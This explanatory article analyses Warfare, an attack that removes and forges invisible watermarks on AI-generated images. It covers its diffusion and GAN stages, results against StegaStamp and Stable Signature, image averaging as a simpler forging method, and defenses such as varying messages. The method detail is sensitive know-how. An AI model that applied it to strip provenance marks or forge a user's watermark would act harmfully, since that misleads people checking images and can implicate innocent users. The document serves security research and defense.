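# Warfare: an attack that removes and forges watermarks on AI-generated images

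## Invisible watermarks on generated images and how they are checked

An invisible watermark is a pattern of small changes to an image's pixels. People do not notice the pattern, but special software can find it and read a short message from it. Companies that run AI image generators add these watermarks so that they, or anyone they give the software to, can later tell where an image came from. Warfare is an attack on these watermarks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported that an attacker who has nothing from the company except watermarked images can learn to remove the watermark from an image and to add it to an image the company never made.

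### Why providers mark images

The most obvious reason to watermark a generated image is to let people know that it is AI-made. A company can record this in the file's metadata, the text fields that accompany a picture, but metadata is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips it on upload (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). A watermark is part of the picture, so copies usually carry it too.

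Providers also want to trace images. Li and colleagues note that many services forbid users to sell the images they generate. A provider that finds such an image on sale can use the watermark to show that its own system made it. If each user's images carry a different message, the provider can also identify the account used to make fake news or other harmful images. Identifying an account demands much more of a watermark than labeling an image "AI-made", because a mistake can implicate the wrong person.

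Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. That period has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) reported on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing, or content from before August.

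The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but the article does not prescribe a technique. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026, gives more concrete guidance. Its central requirement is that signatories use at least two methods in most cases, such as digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single method is reliable enough at present (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*, 2026). Signatories also promise to offer a detection tool and to make their marks as hard to remove as they can (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

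Google counted 10 billion items marked with its watermark, SynthID, when it introduced a detection website for journalists and researchers in May 2025. By October 2026 it reported more than 180 billion marked images and videos, and over a million checks a day across its products (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). Google opened the website to the public that month (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The website finds only marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, which all use SynthID. A positive result means that one of their systems probably made or edited the file. An image may still be AI-generated if the website finds no mark, since it may come from another company's generator or may have lost its mark through heavy editing.

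### Message, embedder, decoder and threshold

The watermarking schemes that Warfare attacks have four parts: a message, an embedder, a decoder and a threshold. The message is a string of bits that the provider chooses to identify itself or one of its users. The embedder hides this message in the image. The decoder produces a string of the same length from any image, watermarked or not, so its output alone doesn't show that an image is watermarked. The provider has to compare that output with the embedded message, and the threshold sets how closely the two must match.

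The measure of closeness is bit accuracy, the share of the message's bits that the decoder reads correctly. If the message has *L* bits and the decoder's output differs from it in *d* places, bit accuracy is (*L* − *d*)/*L*. An undamaged marked image should score at or near 100%, and an unmarked one about 50%, because a guess at a bit is right half the time. The provider declares the watermark present if bit accuracy is at or above a detection threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 80%. A threshold of 100% would miss any marked image in which compression or cropping had flipped even one bit, while a threshold of 60% would flag many unmarked images.

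If at least 80% of a 32-bit message must match, the provider requires 26 correct bits and tolerates at most six errors. Suppose the decoder outputs random bits for an unmarked image, each with an independent 50% chance of being correct. Of the 2³² possible strings (about 4.29 billion), 1,149,017 match the message in at least 26 places, so an unmarked image passes about 0.027% of the time, or once in some 3,700 images. An 8-bit message requires 7 correct bits. Nine of the 256 possible strings meet that threshold, so an unmarked image passes about 3.5% of the time, or once in 28 images. Over a billion unmarked images, the 32-bit message would produce roughly 270,000 false alarms and the 8-bit message 35 million.

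A longer message lowers the false-alarm rate but requires more changes to the picture. Engineers often measure such changes by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two images pixel by pixel and is given in decibels, with higher values meaning a closer match. For ordinary images, whose brightness values run from 0 to 255, a PSNR of 30 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 8 steps per pixel, and 20 decibels to about 25. Li and colleagues embedded messages of four different lengths in images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and measured how much the marked images differed from the originals. The table shows their measurements alongside the false-alarm rates calculated for random bits and an 80% threshold.

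| Message length | Bits that must match | Chance that random bits pass | PSNR of marked image against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4 | 6.25% | 27.81 dB |
| 8 bits | 7 | 3.5% | 25.23 dB |
| 16 bits | 13 | 1.1% | 22.71 dB |
| 32 bits | 26 | 0.027% | 19.99 dB |

Larger images ease the conflict because they have more pixels for hiding the same message. In 64-by-64-pixel face photographs, a 32-bit message left the marked image at about 30.7 decibels. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners hides 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image, according to Rijo's explainer.

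False matches are more likely when a provider uses watermarks to trace individual users. Suppose a provider gives each of 10,000 users a different 32-bit message and compares a suspicious image with all of them. Random bits have only a 0.027% chance of matching any one user, but they would match two or three of the 10,000 on average. A threshold that works well for checking whether the provider's system made an image can therefore be far too lax for identifying which user made it, so the provider needs a longer message or a stricter threshold.

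All these percentages assume random, independent bits, an assumption that may not hold for a real decoder. In the face-photograph experiment, unmarked images to which Li and colleagues had made mild edits, such as changes of brightness, scored about 52% on average. That is close to chance, but it does not show how often a single image scores far higher. If errors tend to cluster, high scores will be more common than the calculation suggests. Google's engineers avoid the assumption. Rijo explains that they run the SynthID decoder on test sets of marked and unmarked images and derive its operating point from the observed scores. Unlike the simple scheme, SynthID's decoder also scores whether a mark is present separately from reading the message, so a damaged image can still register as marked when its message is unreadable.

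### Marks added afterwards and marks made with the image

Providers can add a watermark at two points. They add a post hoc watermark after the generator has finished the image. StegaStamp, a post hoc scheme from 2020, uses two neural networks. The first takes a finished image and a bit string and returns a nearly identical image with the string hidden inside, and the second reads the string back. Li and colleagues used StegaStamp for most of their experiments because earlier work had found its watermarks the hardest to remove. SynthID for images is also post hoc.

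An in-generation watermark, which the *Warfare* paper calls "prior", is added while the image is being generated. One example is Stable Signature, published in 2023 for the Stable Diffusion family of image generators. Stable Diffusion first composes an image in a compressed form, and a final network then turns that form into pixels. The model's owner retrains this final network so that every image it produces contains a fixed bit string. The *Warfare* paper lists Stable Signature among the prior methods in its survey of the field but calls it post hoc in its account of the experiments. "In-generation" is the better description because no separate embedder alters the finished image.

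With a post hoc scheme, a provider can change the message from one image to the next, which suits a service with many users, and Google can use a single embedder for all its present and future image models. But the embedder has to alter a finished picture, which reduces its quality somewhat. Someone who runs the generator on their own computer can also easily leave out a separate embedder. A mark that Stable Signature has trained into the model is harder for them to avoid, but its string is fixed, so each new message takes a newly trained network. This makes it clumsy for telling users apart.

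Both types of watermark are checked by decoding bits from the image, counting how many match the expected ones and comparing that count with a threshold. An attack that shifts the count can therefore threaten either type.

### Removal and forging

Removal means changing a watermarked image so that the provider no longer detects the watermark. The provider then can't use it to enforce its terms or trace the user, and people who check the image get a negative result even though it is AI-made. Forging means changing an unmarked image so that the provider wrongly detects its watermark. In the case Li and colleagues consider, an attacker takes a harmful picture from another source and adds an innocent user's watermark message so that the provider blames that user. Forging can also discredit a real photograph. SynthID's detector can return the statement that a file "was made or edited with Google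 AI", and a forged watermark on an authentic news photograph would trigger that statement.

Forging a watermark is harder than removing one. With a 32-bit message and an 80% threshold, removal succeeds once any seven bits are wrong. Any damage that reduces the decoder's output to chance is enough, so the attacker's main difficulty is keeping the image presentable. A forger has to match at least 26 of the 32 bits, which random noise would do only about once in 3,700 attempts. The forger therefore has to learn something about what the provider's watermark looks like for that message.

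Many experts worried less about forged watermarks than removed ones. Li and colleagues quote the conclusions of a workshop that Google hosted in June 2023, whose participants judged that adding a false watermark seemed harder than removing a real one, especially when the scheme uses a secret key. The participants also held that existing watermarks withstand attack only as long as the attacker has no access to the detection algorithm. Li and colleagues dispute both points in *Warfare*.

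### What the attacker has and lacks

Whether the attack succeeds depends on what information the attacker has. Li and colleagues assume the attacker can collect images from the target service that all carry the same message. These images come from the attacker's own account for removal and from the victim's for forging. The shared message matters because the mark stays constant across thousands of pictures with different content, so a neural network can learn it. A provider that changed the message with every image would take this advantage away.

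The attacker has no clean originals. The service marks every image it releases, so a network cannot learn the difference directly from pairs of the same picture with and without the mark. The attacker also doesn't know which watermarking scheme or image generator the provider uses. Several earlier attacks needed one or more of these. The attacker cannot use the decoder either, and so cannot test whether an altered image would pass. This last assumption no longer fully holds for some services. Anyone with an account can submit an image to Google's public detector, although Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports daily limits and a ban on bulk checking by software.

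The attacker does have two widely available kinds of neural network. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Given a real picture with noise added, it produces a cleaned-up version, and the amount of noise determines how closely this resembles the original. Warfare uses such a model to make substitutes for the clean images the attacker lacks. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes or alters images, and the discriminator classifies each image as belonging to one of two groups. Both improve until the generator's images pass for members of the group it is imitating. In Warfare, the two groups are watermarked and unwatermarked images.

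## How Warfare removes and forges a watermark

Li and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2023 as *Towards the Vulnerability of Watermarking Artificial Intelligence Generated Content*, and called the attack WMaGi. By December 2023 they had renamed the attack Warfare and the paper *Warfare: Breaking the Watermark Protection of AI-Generated Content*. The fourth version, from February 2025, added a more efficient variant, Warfare-Plus, and tests against Stable Signature, a scheme that trains the image generator to embed a fixed message.

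### What the 2023 workshop had concluded

*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reports two conclusions from a Google workshop that the Warfare paper was written to refute. The first is that watermarks work only while attackers don't have the detector, and the second is that forging a watermark seems harder than removing one.

Li and colleagues call this the workshop's consensus, but Barrett and colleagues, who wrote up the workshop, claim less. They warn that their viewpoint is biased toward the people who spoke and attended. They already considered removal easy, mostly with text in mind, where paraphrasing is often enough, and they stated that no provably robust watermark exists. The two papers therefore differ little on removal. The workshop treated a secret detector as necessary for a watermark to withstand attacks, and Warfare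 is meant to show that secrecy isn't sufficient.

The main disagreement is over forging, which Barrett and colleagues expected a secret key to make hard. They did cite work in which attackers inferred the hidden signature of watermarked AI text and inserted it into human-written text. Warfare tries to copy the pattern that the provider's embedder leaves in the image, without trying to recover a key. If the copy is good enough, the decoder will read the right message from it.

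### Making a substitute for the clean originals

The first version of the paper described the work as the first to consider forging, but Wang, Lin and colleagues had forged image watermarks two years earlier in *Watermark Faker* (2021). They assumed that the attacker has pairs of images, an original and its watermarked version, and trained a neural network to turn the first into the second. This task is fairly direct because the two images differ only in the watermark.

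Warfare's attacker has no such pairs, so the attack works in three stages:

1. The attacker collects images that all carry the same watermark message.
2. A pretrained diffusion model turns them into unmarked copies, which the paper calls mediator images.
3. A GAN learns to convert images from one of these two sets so that they resemble the other.

In the second stage, the attacker adds heavy noise to each marked image and uses the diffusion model to remove it. A watermark consists of small changes to pixel values, which the noise overwhelms. The diffusion model then rebuilds a plausible picture from what survives, mainly the larger shapes and colors. It fills in the fine detail from what it learned about other images. It never learned this provider's watermark, so it doesn't restore the pattern. Li and colleagues note that the diffusion model may carry a watermark of its own, as long as its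 message is different.

The mediator images are poor copies. In the experiment that hid a 32-bit message in small face photographs, the decoder did no better than chance on them, so the watermark was gone, but many of the faces no longer looked like the same person. The mediator images' PSNR against the clean originals was only 15.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 40 brightness steps per pixel, compared with about 7 for the watermark itself.

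For these photographs, denoising alone removes the watermark but damages the picture. It is also slow, and it cannot forge the victim's watermark because the diffusion model has no information about it. The GAN in the third stage addresses all three problems. The attacker needs the diffusion model only to prepare the training images. Once trained, the GAN's generator alters each new image in a single quick pass.

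### What the generator learns to do

To remove a watermark, the generator takes a marked image and produces an altered version. The discriminator is trained to score mediator images high and the generator's images low, while the generator is trained to produce images that score higher. The scores are unbounded, and the gap between the two sets' average scores estimates how different the sets are. The generator can use this estimate to improve even while the discriminator still separates the sets easily.

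A high score is only half of what the generator needs, because the result also has to remain the same picture. In simplified form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the marked images:

*L* = −*a* · *D*(*G*(*x*)) + *b* · *d*(*G*(*x*), *x*)

*x* is the marked image, *G*(*x*) is the generator's altered version and *D*(*G*(*x*)) is the discriminator's score. The last term, *d*(*G*(*x*), *x*), measures how much the generator has changed the image. It is the sum of two measures of pixel differences and a third that compares a separate neural network's representations of the two images, which is closer to how people perceive similarity than pixel differences are. The weights *a* and *b* set the balance between the two parts.

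If the first part dominates, the generator can lower *L* by making its images resemble mediator images in every respect, including their altered faces and lost detail. If the second part dominates, its best option is to return the image unchanged, which makes *d* zero and leaves the watermark in place. Barrett and colleagues describe the same tension for removal attacks in general. They treat removal as a game that the attacker wins when the provider no longer detects the watermark, and point out that the rules must limit changes to the image because the attacker could otherwise win by submitting any unmarked picture.

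Li and colleagues designed the generator to produce a correction rather than redraw the picture from scratch, and they add this correction to the input image. A correction of zero leaves the image unchanged. Ideally, the correction for removal would be the watermark pattern with its sign reversed, so that the two cancel out.

### Swapping the sets turns removal into forging

To forge a watermark, Warfare uses the same training procedure but swaps the two sets of images. The generator takes mediator images, and the discriminator learns to give high scores to marked images. The second part of the formula keeps each output close to its mediator image. The generator learns to raise the score by adding the watermark pattern. Once trained, it lets the attacker apply that pattern to an unmarked image from any source.

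Li and colleagues also describe how an attacker can replace a watermark by running one generator after the other. The first removes the existing message, and the second, trained on another user's or company's images, adds a different one. A provider that traced the resulting image would be led to that other user or company.

The symmetry applies only to training. A forger still has to get most of the message right, and the generator has to add the same pattern to images that look somewhat different from those it was trained on. It is trained on flawed mediator images, but the attacker wants to use it on real photographs or images from other generators.

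### Why a repeated message gives the pattern away

A watermarked image is the sum of a picture and a pattern. If the embedder hides the shared message in much the same way each time, the pattern hardly varies between images. The pattern is then one of the few features that consistently separate marked images from unmarked ones, so a discriminator trained to tell the two sets apart will come to rely on it. The generator can then improve its score only by removing or adding the pattern.

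When Li and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the forged one, the remainder looked similar to the pattern left by the real embedder. They concluded that the generator had learned how the embedder works, but the similarity shows only that it had learned what the embedder produces for this one message.

*WMCopier* (2025), a later forging attack, relies on the same regularity but trains a diffusion model on watermarked images instead of using a GAN. Each denoising step shifts the model's output slightly toward those images, and over many steps the shifts add up until the finished image carries the watermark. To forge a watermark, the attacker converts a clean image into noise by a method that preserves its content, then uses the trained model to turn the noise back into an image. Two quite different kinds of network can learn the pattern, which suggests that the weakness lies more in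 the watermarks than in Warfare itself.

A content-dependent watermark, whose pattern changes with the picture, should be harder to copy because the pattern does not transfer easily to another picture. Most current schemes take the picture into account when they embed a message. But according to *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025), the schemes' training usually doesn't force the pattern to vary with the picture, and the resulting patterns are often fairly static. An attacker can copy some of them just by averaging many marked images.

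The other way to deprive Warfare of its regularity is to vary the message. Souček and colleagues write that a main drawback of Warfare and similar attacks is that they need thousands of images with the same message, since newer schemes can change the message by user or by date. Changing it by user doesn't help much, because Warfare takes all its images from a single user. Changing it by date limits how many images share a message, which probably hinders forging more than removal. Attackers who want to remove their own watermark can generate many images in a day, but to forge someone else's they depend on what that person has published. A provider can't rely on this limit alone, because a generator already trained on one message needs far fewer images to adapt to another.

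Li and colleagues propose a stronger version of this defense, in which the provider assigns each account a group of messages and picks one at random for every image. If a bit is 1 in half of the messages and 0 in the other half, the collected images have no consistent value for that bit, so a generator cannot learn to forge it. The effect on removal is less clear, since a generator might still learn to disrupt whatever pattern it finds.

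This defense requires the provider to tell many more messages apart. If each of 10,000 users had 100 messages instead of one, the random bits from an unmarked image would match about 270 of the million 32-bit messages on average at the 80% threshold, instead of two or three. The provider would need longer messages, which would lower image quality.

### Mediator images differ in more than the watermark

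The two sets differ in more than the watermark, because the diffusion model also removes detail and alters faces in the mediator images. The discriminator has no information about which differences come from the watermark, so it will use any that help it separate the sets. A removal generator could therefore learn to imitate the diffusion model's flaws, and a forging generator could learn to repair them.

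The discriminator compares sets of images, not individual mediator images with the marked images they came from. If denoising turns one face into another equally ordinary face, the set as a whole may look much the same. But Li and colleagues found that the denoised face photographs did differ from the clean ones as a set, so some of the diffusion model's flaws were consistent enough for a discriminator to detect.

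The closeness term penalizes large changes, and altering a face takes much larger changes than altering a watermark. The generator's least penalized way to raise its score is usually a small correction that works on nearly every image, and such a correction can remove or add a fixed watermark pattern. But the penalty depends only on the size of a change, so it doesn't separate the watermark from other small, consistent differences. If denoising slightly smooths every image, for example, the generator can imitate that smoothing with little penalty.

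The PSNR figures from the face photographs suggest that this is roughly what happened. After removal, the images scored 26.6 decibels against the clean originals, far better than the 15.8 of the mediator images, so the generator had not copied most of their flaws. But it had changed more than the watermark, since removing only the watermark would have raised the score above the marked images' 30.7. When forging, the generator changed the pictures about twice as much as the provider's own embedder did, and the forged images scored 24.9 decibels.

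### Warfare-Plus

Warfare-Plus skips the slowest part of Warfare, which is making the mediator images. Instead, the attacker uses a public image generator to produce unmarked images unrelated to the marked ones, and trains the GAN between these two sets. Li and colleagues tried this against Stable Signature, whose fixed message suits this kind of attack. Preparation time fell from about 42 hours to under two, and the attack still worked for both removal and forging.

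The success of Warfare-Plus shows that the attacker doesn't need matched pairs of images, even approximate ones. In the original Warfare, each mediator image is a distorted copy of a marked image, made by denoising it, but the training objective doesn't use that pairing. It compares the generator's output with its input and with the other set of images as a whole. Li and colleagues therefore concluded that the denoised copies are not essential.

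The two sets still have to be similar apart from the watermark. If the marked images were portraits and the unmarked ones landscapes, the discriminator could separate them by subject without learning to detect the watermark. The Stable Signature test made this similarity easier to achieve because its marked images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public model whose output other public models can approximate. A company whose private generator has a distinctive style might be a harder target. Mediator images would work better in that case because they keep the subjects and composition of the marked images.

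A watermark that survived heavy noise and denoising would block the original Warfare, because the mediator images would still carry it and the GAN would have no difference to learn. Li and colleagues argue that such a watermark would not stop Warfare-Plus, whose unmarked training images never contained it. But the generator would still have to remove a very robust pattern with small changes, which may not be possible. Robustness could make forging easier, since a decoder that detects a badly damaged watermark may also detect an imperfect copy.

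## What the authors' own experiments showed

In all their main tests, Li and colleagues pushed average bit accuracy below the 80% threshold when they removed a watermark and above 90% when they forged one. The forging results matter more because simpler methods could already remove the same watermarks, though often with more damage to the picture, while none of the other methods tested could forge them. Warfare did worse on larger and more varied photographs. Early claims about its speed left out most of the work.

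### The test images and watermarks

Most of the tests applied StegaStamp, the post hoc scheme, to real photographs that stood in for generated images. The photographs came from CIFAR-10 and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that Li and colleagues shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. They gave 100,000 of the faces to a simulated provider and 10,000 to a simulated attacker. Because the watermark was added to existing photographs, Li and colleagues could compare every attacked image with its clean original.

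Li and colleagues also attacked two generators that embed watermarks as they create images. One was WGAN-div, a GAN that they trained on watermarked CelebA faces. The other was EDM, a diffusion model that other researchers had trained on portraits carrying a 64-bit message. These generators' images have no clean originals, so the team could measure bit accuracy but not PSNR. They later attacked Stable Signature, using 512-by-512-pixel images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, in the test that comes closest to what an image service delivers.

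The experiments did not include SynthID, the most widely used watermark, or Tree-Ring, which places its pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Such a pattern affects the composition of the picture, so small corrections to pixel values may not be enough to remove or copy it.

In the CelebA tests, the diffusion model that made the mediator images had been trained on CelebA, so it suited the pictures unusually well. A real attacker might not have such a well-matched model.

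The table shows average bit accuracy after each attack. "Denoising alone" means heavy denoising without the GAN.

| Watermark and images | Removal | Removal by denoising alone | Forging |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, 32 bits, CelebA faces | 51.98% | 47.20% | 99.11% |
| StegaStamp, 48 bits, CelebA faces | 54.36% | 53.75% | 94.61% |
| WGAN-div, 32 bits, faces | 52.12% | 47.16% | 95.72% |
| EDM, 64 bits, portraits | 64.56% | 51.69% | 90.75% |
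| Stable Signature, Stable Diffusion 2.1 images | 49.22% | 48.29% | 99.08% |
| Stable Signature, attacked with Warfare-Plus | 49.95% | 48.29% | 97.03% |

The longer StegaStamp message made both attacks slightly harder. Results on the small CIFAR-10 images were similar to those on faces. When the messages were 8 bits long and the attack trained on 25,000 watermarked images, bit accuracy was 47.80% after removal and 97.84% after forging.

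### Removal was already possible

Li and colleagues compared Warfare with eight ordinary edits. Seven of them, including blurring, JPEG compression and brightness changes, left at least 99% of the 32-bit message readable in the CelebA faces. Cropping reduced bit accuracy to 59.89%. They concluded that such edits cannot simply remove the watermark, but cropping does remove it by their own threshold, although it also cuts off the edges of the picture.

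Denoising alone also removed the watermark. Heavy noise left bit accuracy lower than Warfare did, and light noise left it at 67.82%, still well below the threshold. Warfare's advantage on CelebA was image quality, with a PSNR about 11 decibels higher than heavy denoising and 6 higher than light denoising.

A second measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), gives the same ranking. It compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. Measured against the clean faces, the marked images scored 4, Warfare's images 10 and the heavily denoised ones 82. Light denoising, which uses less noise, still scored 73.

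Denoising did less visible damage to photographs of bedrooms than to faces. When Li and colleagues tried it on bedroom images from the LSUN collection, at 256 by 256 pixels, bit accuracy fell to 51.81%, and they described the results as very close to the inputs. The PSNR was only about 20 decibels, but a bedroom is still recognizable when its textures change slightly, while a face with slightly different features may look like someone else. They considered removal so easy on these images that they tested Warfare only for forging.

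The EDM watermark was weak. JPEG compression alone reduced its bit accuracy to 52.90%, and blurring reduced it to 64.10%. Warfare removed the watermark no better than either, reducing bit accuracy to 64.56%, but it kept the images statistically closer to clean photographs. A provider could not detect the watermark in a typical single image at the 80% threshold. However, because unmarked images scored only about 51%, the provider might notice the difference by averaging over many images from the same source.

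### Forging was the main advance

None of the ordinary edits or denoising methods could forge a watermark. Clean images scored between about 46% and 52% after these treatments in the CelebA, WGAN-div and EDM tests, and denoising also failed to forge Stable Signature.

This comparison is less demanding than it looks, because none of these methods uses any information about the provider's message and so none should be expected to beat chance. A harder test would compare Warfare with another method that learns from the marked images, such as averaging them to extract a fixed pattern. The forging scores still show that an attacker who had only marked images could produce pictures from which the provider's decoder read nearly all of the right message.

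Li and colleagues also replaced one message with another in the CelebA faces. The decoder read the new message with 98.86% accuracy, almost as well as when the message was forged on images that had never carried a watermark. Image quality was about the same as for forging alone, with a PSNR of 25.0 decibels against the clean originals.

### Adapting to a new message

Li and colleagues tested how much protection changing the message offers. They further trained the generators, which they had trained on one 32-bit message, on a small number of images with a different message.

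| Images with the new message | Bit accuracy after removal | Bit accuracy after forging |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.98% | 72.64% |
| 50 | 53.31% | 83.18% |
| 100 | 53.27% | 93.47% |

Ten images were enough for removal, although the picture quality improved with more. Forging needed about 50 images to pass the threshold on average.

Most of the forging score with ten images could come from overlap between the old and new messages. They have the same bit in 20 of their 32 positions, so a generator that kept forging the old message perfectly would match 62.5% of the new one. Ten images added only about ten percentage points to that baseline. With 100 images the gain was 31 points, which is good evidence that the generator had learned the new message.

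These numbers apply only to a generator already trained on 10,000 faces marked by the same scheme, so they don't show that 50 images are enough to forge a watermark without that training. But an attacker could do the training on images from their own account.

### Larger and more varied pictures

Forging fell short on the LSUN bedrooms. Li and colleagues used 10,000 marked images and a 32-bit message, as they had for the faces, but bit accuracy leveled off at around 75%, or 24 correct bits, two fewer than the threshold requires. In the main text they nevertheless called Warfare effective for large and complex images, citing forged pictures that viewers would struggle to tell from clean ones. Those examples show that the forged images look good, but a forgery also has to pass the provider's check.

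The authors attributed the weaker bedroom results to the small generator and the limited training data, and expected both to be easy to improve. The watermark's faintness may also have contributed, because a fainter pattern gives the discriminator less to detect. Marked bedroom images had a PSNR of 39.5 decibels against the originals, or a typical change of fewer than three brightness steps per pixel, compared with about seven on the faces.

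Image size alone cannot explain the failure, since forging reached 99.08% on the Stable Signature images, which were even larger. The two tests used different watermarking schemes and different images, so they don't show which of these caused the gap in results. Still, they show that success against one scheme at high resolution is weak evidence that the attack will succeed against another.

Li and colleagues also applied a trained removal generator, without retraining, to Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of many kinds of objects and animals. About 90% of the bits remained readable, so the provider would still detect the watermark in a typical image. This suggests the generator had not learned one correction that cancels the watermark in any picture. Either the watermark differs more between kinds of pictures than the tests on faces suggest, or the generator's correction depends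 on the pictures resembling its training images. In both cases, an attacker would need training images similar to the ones they want to alter.

### Average accuracy and the share of images that pass

Nearly all the results are averages over many images, but a provider checks images one at a time. Some images can fall below the threshold even when the average is above it, and vice versa.

The difference hardly matters for the best forging results. At 99.11% accuracy, the decoder misreads an average of 0.28 bits per image, and a forgery fails only if at least seven bits are wrong. Even in the worst case, where the errors are spread so that each failed forgery has exactly seven, only about 4% of the forgeries would fail.

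Scores nearer the threshold are harder to interpret. If each bit of a forged message were correct with the same probability, independently of the others, about 71% of forgeries would pass at the 83.18% bit accuracy that Li and colleagues reached with 50 images of a new message, and about 28% would pass at the 75% they reached on bedroom images. But if the generator got the same eight bits wrong in every bedroom image, none of those forgeries would pass. The average would be 75% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many forgeries would pass.

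Removal has the opposite problem, because an average close to 50% can include a few intact watermarks. If one image in 25 kept its whole message and the other 24 scored exactly 50%, the average would be 52%, the same as Warfare's result on the CelebA faces. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened. But a provider looking for someone who sells hundreds of its images needs to find only a few surviving watermarks, so the share of images that keep their watermarks matters more than the average. Publishing the share of images on each side of the threshold would have shown how many watermarks survived.

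The StegaStamp tests also used only two messages, too few to show whether some are harder to forge than others. Most used the bits 1000 repeated to the required length. The other message, used in the adaptation test, had no such pattern, and forging it reached 93.47%, so the method does not depend on a repeating string.

### How fast the attack is

In early versions of the paper, Warfare ran 5,050 to 11,000 times as fast as denoising. The trained generator processed 1,000 images in 0.46 seconds on one data-center graphics processor. Light denoising of the same number took 2,325 seconds, and heavy denoising took 5,232.

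The comparison counts only the time to run the trained generator. Before that, the attacker has to make the mediator images by heavy denoising, the slower method in the comparison, and then train the GAN. At the measured speed, denoising 10,000 training images takes about 14.5 hours.

The February 2025 version gives fuller timings for Stable Signature. Removing the watermark from 10,000 images took 47.1 hours with Warfare, including preparation and training, and 42.4 hours with denoising alone.

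The attacker makes up the extra time only by using the generator on more images. Denoising took about 15 seconds per image, so if the generator's running time is negligible, Warfare becomes the faster method after about 11,100 images in total. A business that resells generated images could plausibly process that many, but denoising is faster for someone who wants to remove watermarks from only a few.

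Warfare-Plus took 6.64 hours for the same 10,000 images, less than a sixth of the time denoising alone took. By the same calculation, it saves time overall after about 1,600 images. The saving is real but far smaller than the early figures suggested.

### Two messages for one user

In the March 2024 version of the paper, Li and colleagues tested a defense that gives each user several messages. They used two 32-bit messages, the smallest possible group, and each appeared in half of the attacker's training images.

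When a user had two messages, bit accuracy after removal was 71.04% for one and 64.87% for the other, compared with 51.98% when the user had only one. Both averages are below the threshold, so removal still succeeded for a typical image, but more of the watermark survived. Forged images matched 87.53% of the bits in one message and 69.21% in the other. The defense made forging less accurate but did not prevent it, because a forger needs to match only one of the user's messages.

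This was an easy test for the attacker because the two messages had the same bit in 20 positions and differed in 12. A correct bit in a shared position counts toward both scores, and a bit in any other position matches exactly one message. The two forging scores correspond to 28.0 and 22.1 matching bits, or 50.2 together. Subtracting the 12 and halving the rest shows that the generator got about 19 of the 20 shared bits right. In the remaining positions, about nine bits matched the first message and three the second.

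So the generator learned almost everything that the messages had in common and mostly matched one of them where they differed. Li and colleagues attributed this imbalance to randomness in training. A balanced generator could have passed for both messages, because it would have matched the 20 shared bits and half of the other 12, for a total of 26, exactly the number required. If the messages had differed in 16 positions, a balanced generator would have matched only 24 bits of each and failed, but one that favored a single message could still have passed for that message.

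Li and colleagues concluded that the defense reduces the problem but does not solve it. Two messages are too few to judge the general idea. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) later tested a simpler forging attack on Tree-Ring and reports that using four secret keys instead of one cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 2%.

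## Tests by other researchers and evidence from deployed services

Other researchers have since forged watermarks, including that of a commercial service, using only watermarked images. But when Souček and colleagues at Meta and ETH Zurich tested Warfare itself on four post hoc schemes in October 2025, they came close to the original forging results on only one.

### An independent test of forging

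Souček and colleagues tested Warfare on four watermarking schemes: CIN, MBRS, TrustMark and Video Seal. For each one, they trained a separate Warfare model on 1,000 marked and unmarked images, which took six days on eight graphics processors. They then forged the watermark on 100 new photographs.

Souček and colleagues compared Warfare with image averaging, a much simpler method. The attacker subtracts the average of many unmarked images from the average of many marked ones. The pictures mostly cancel out and leave the pattern that the marked images share, which the attacker can add to any picture. Averaging needed only 100 marked images and no training. The researchers also tested their own method, which needs one marked image.

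The table shows bit accuracy after forging. The last column gives the PSNR of the forged images against the unmarked originals, averaged over the four schemes.

| Forging method | Marked images | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfare | 1,000 | 93% | 50% | 53% | 74% | 39.6 dB |
| Image averaging | 100 | 100% | 91% | 61% | 59% | 26.2 dB |
| Souček and colleagues' method | 1 | 100% | 83% | 61% | 83% | 31.3 dB |

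Averaging beat Warfare on every scheme except Video Seal. An attacker who can accept some damage to the image doesn't need a GAN against watermarks like CIN and MBRS.

These scores don't directly show whether a forgery would pass, because the schemes hide messages of different lengths. An 80% match on a 32-bit message such as CIN's is no stricter than a match of about 61% on a 256-bit message such as MBRS's, or about 68% on a 100-bit message. Warfare's MBRS forgeries score no better than chance, so they would fail at any useful threshold. Its 74% on Video Seal is below the 80% that Li and colleagues required, but a provider using a long message might set a threshold low enough for many of these forgeries to pass.

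### Why the decoder has to look at the picture

CIN and MBRS add nearly the same pattern to every image, so averaging across images recovers it. Averaging fails on Video Seal, which adapts its pattern to each image.

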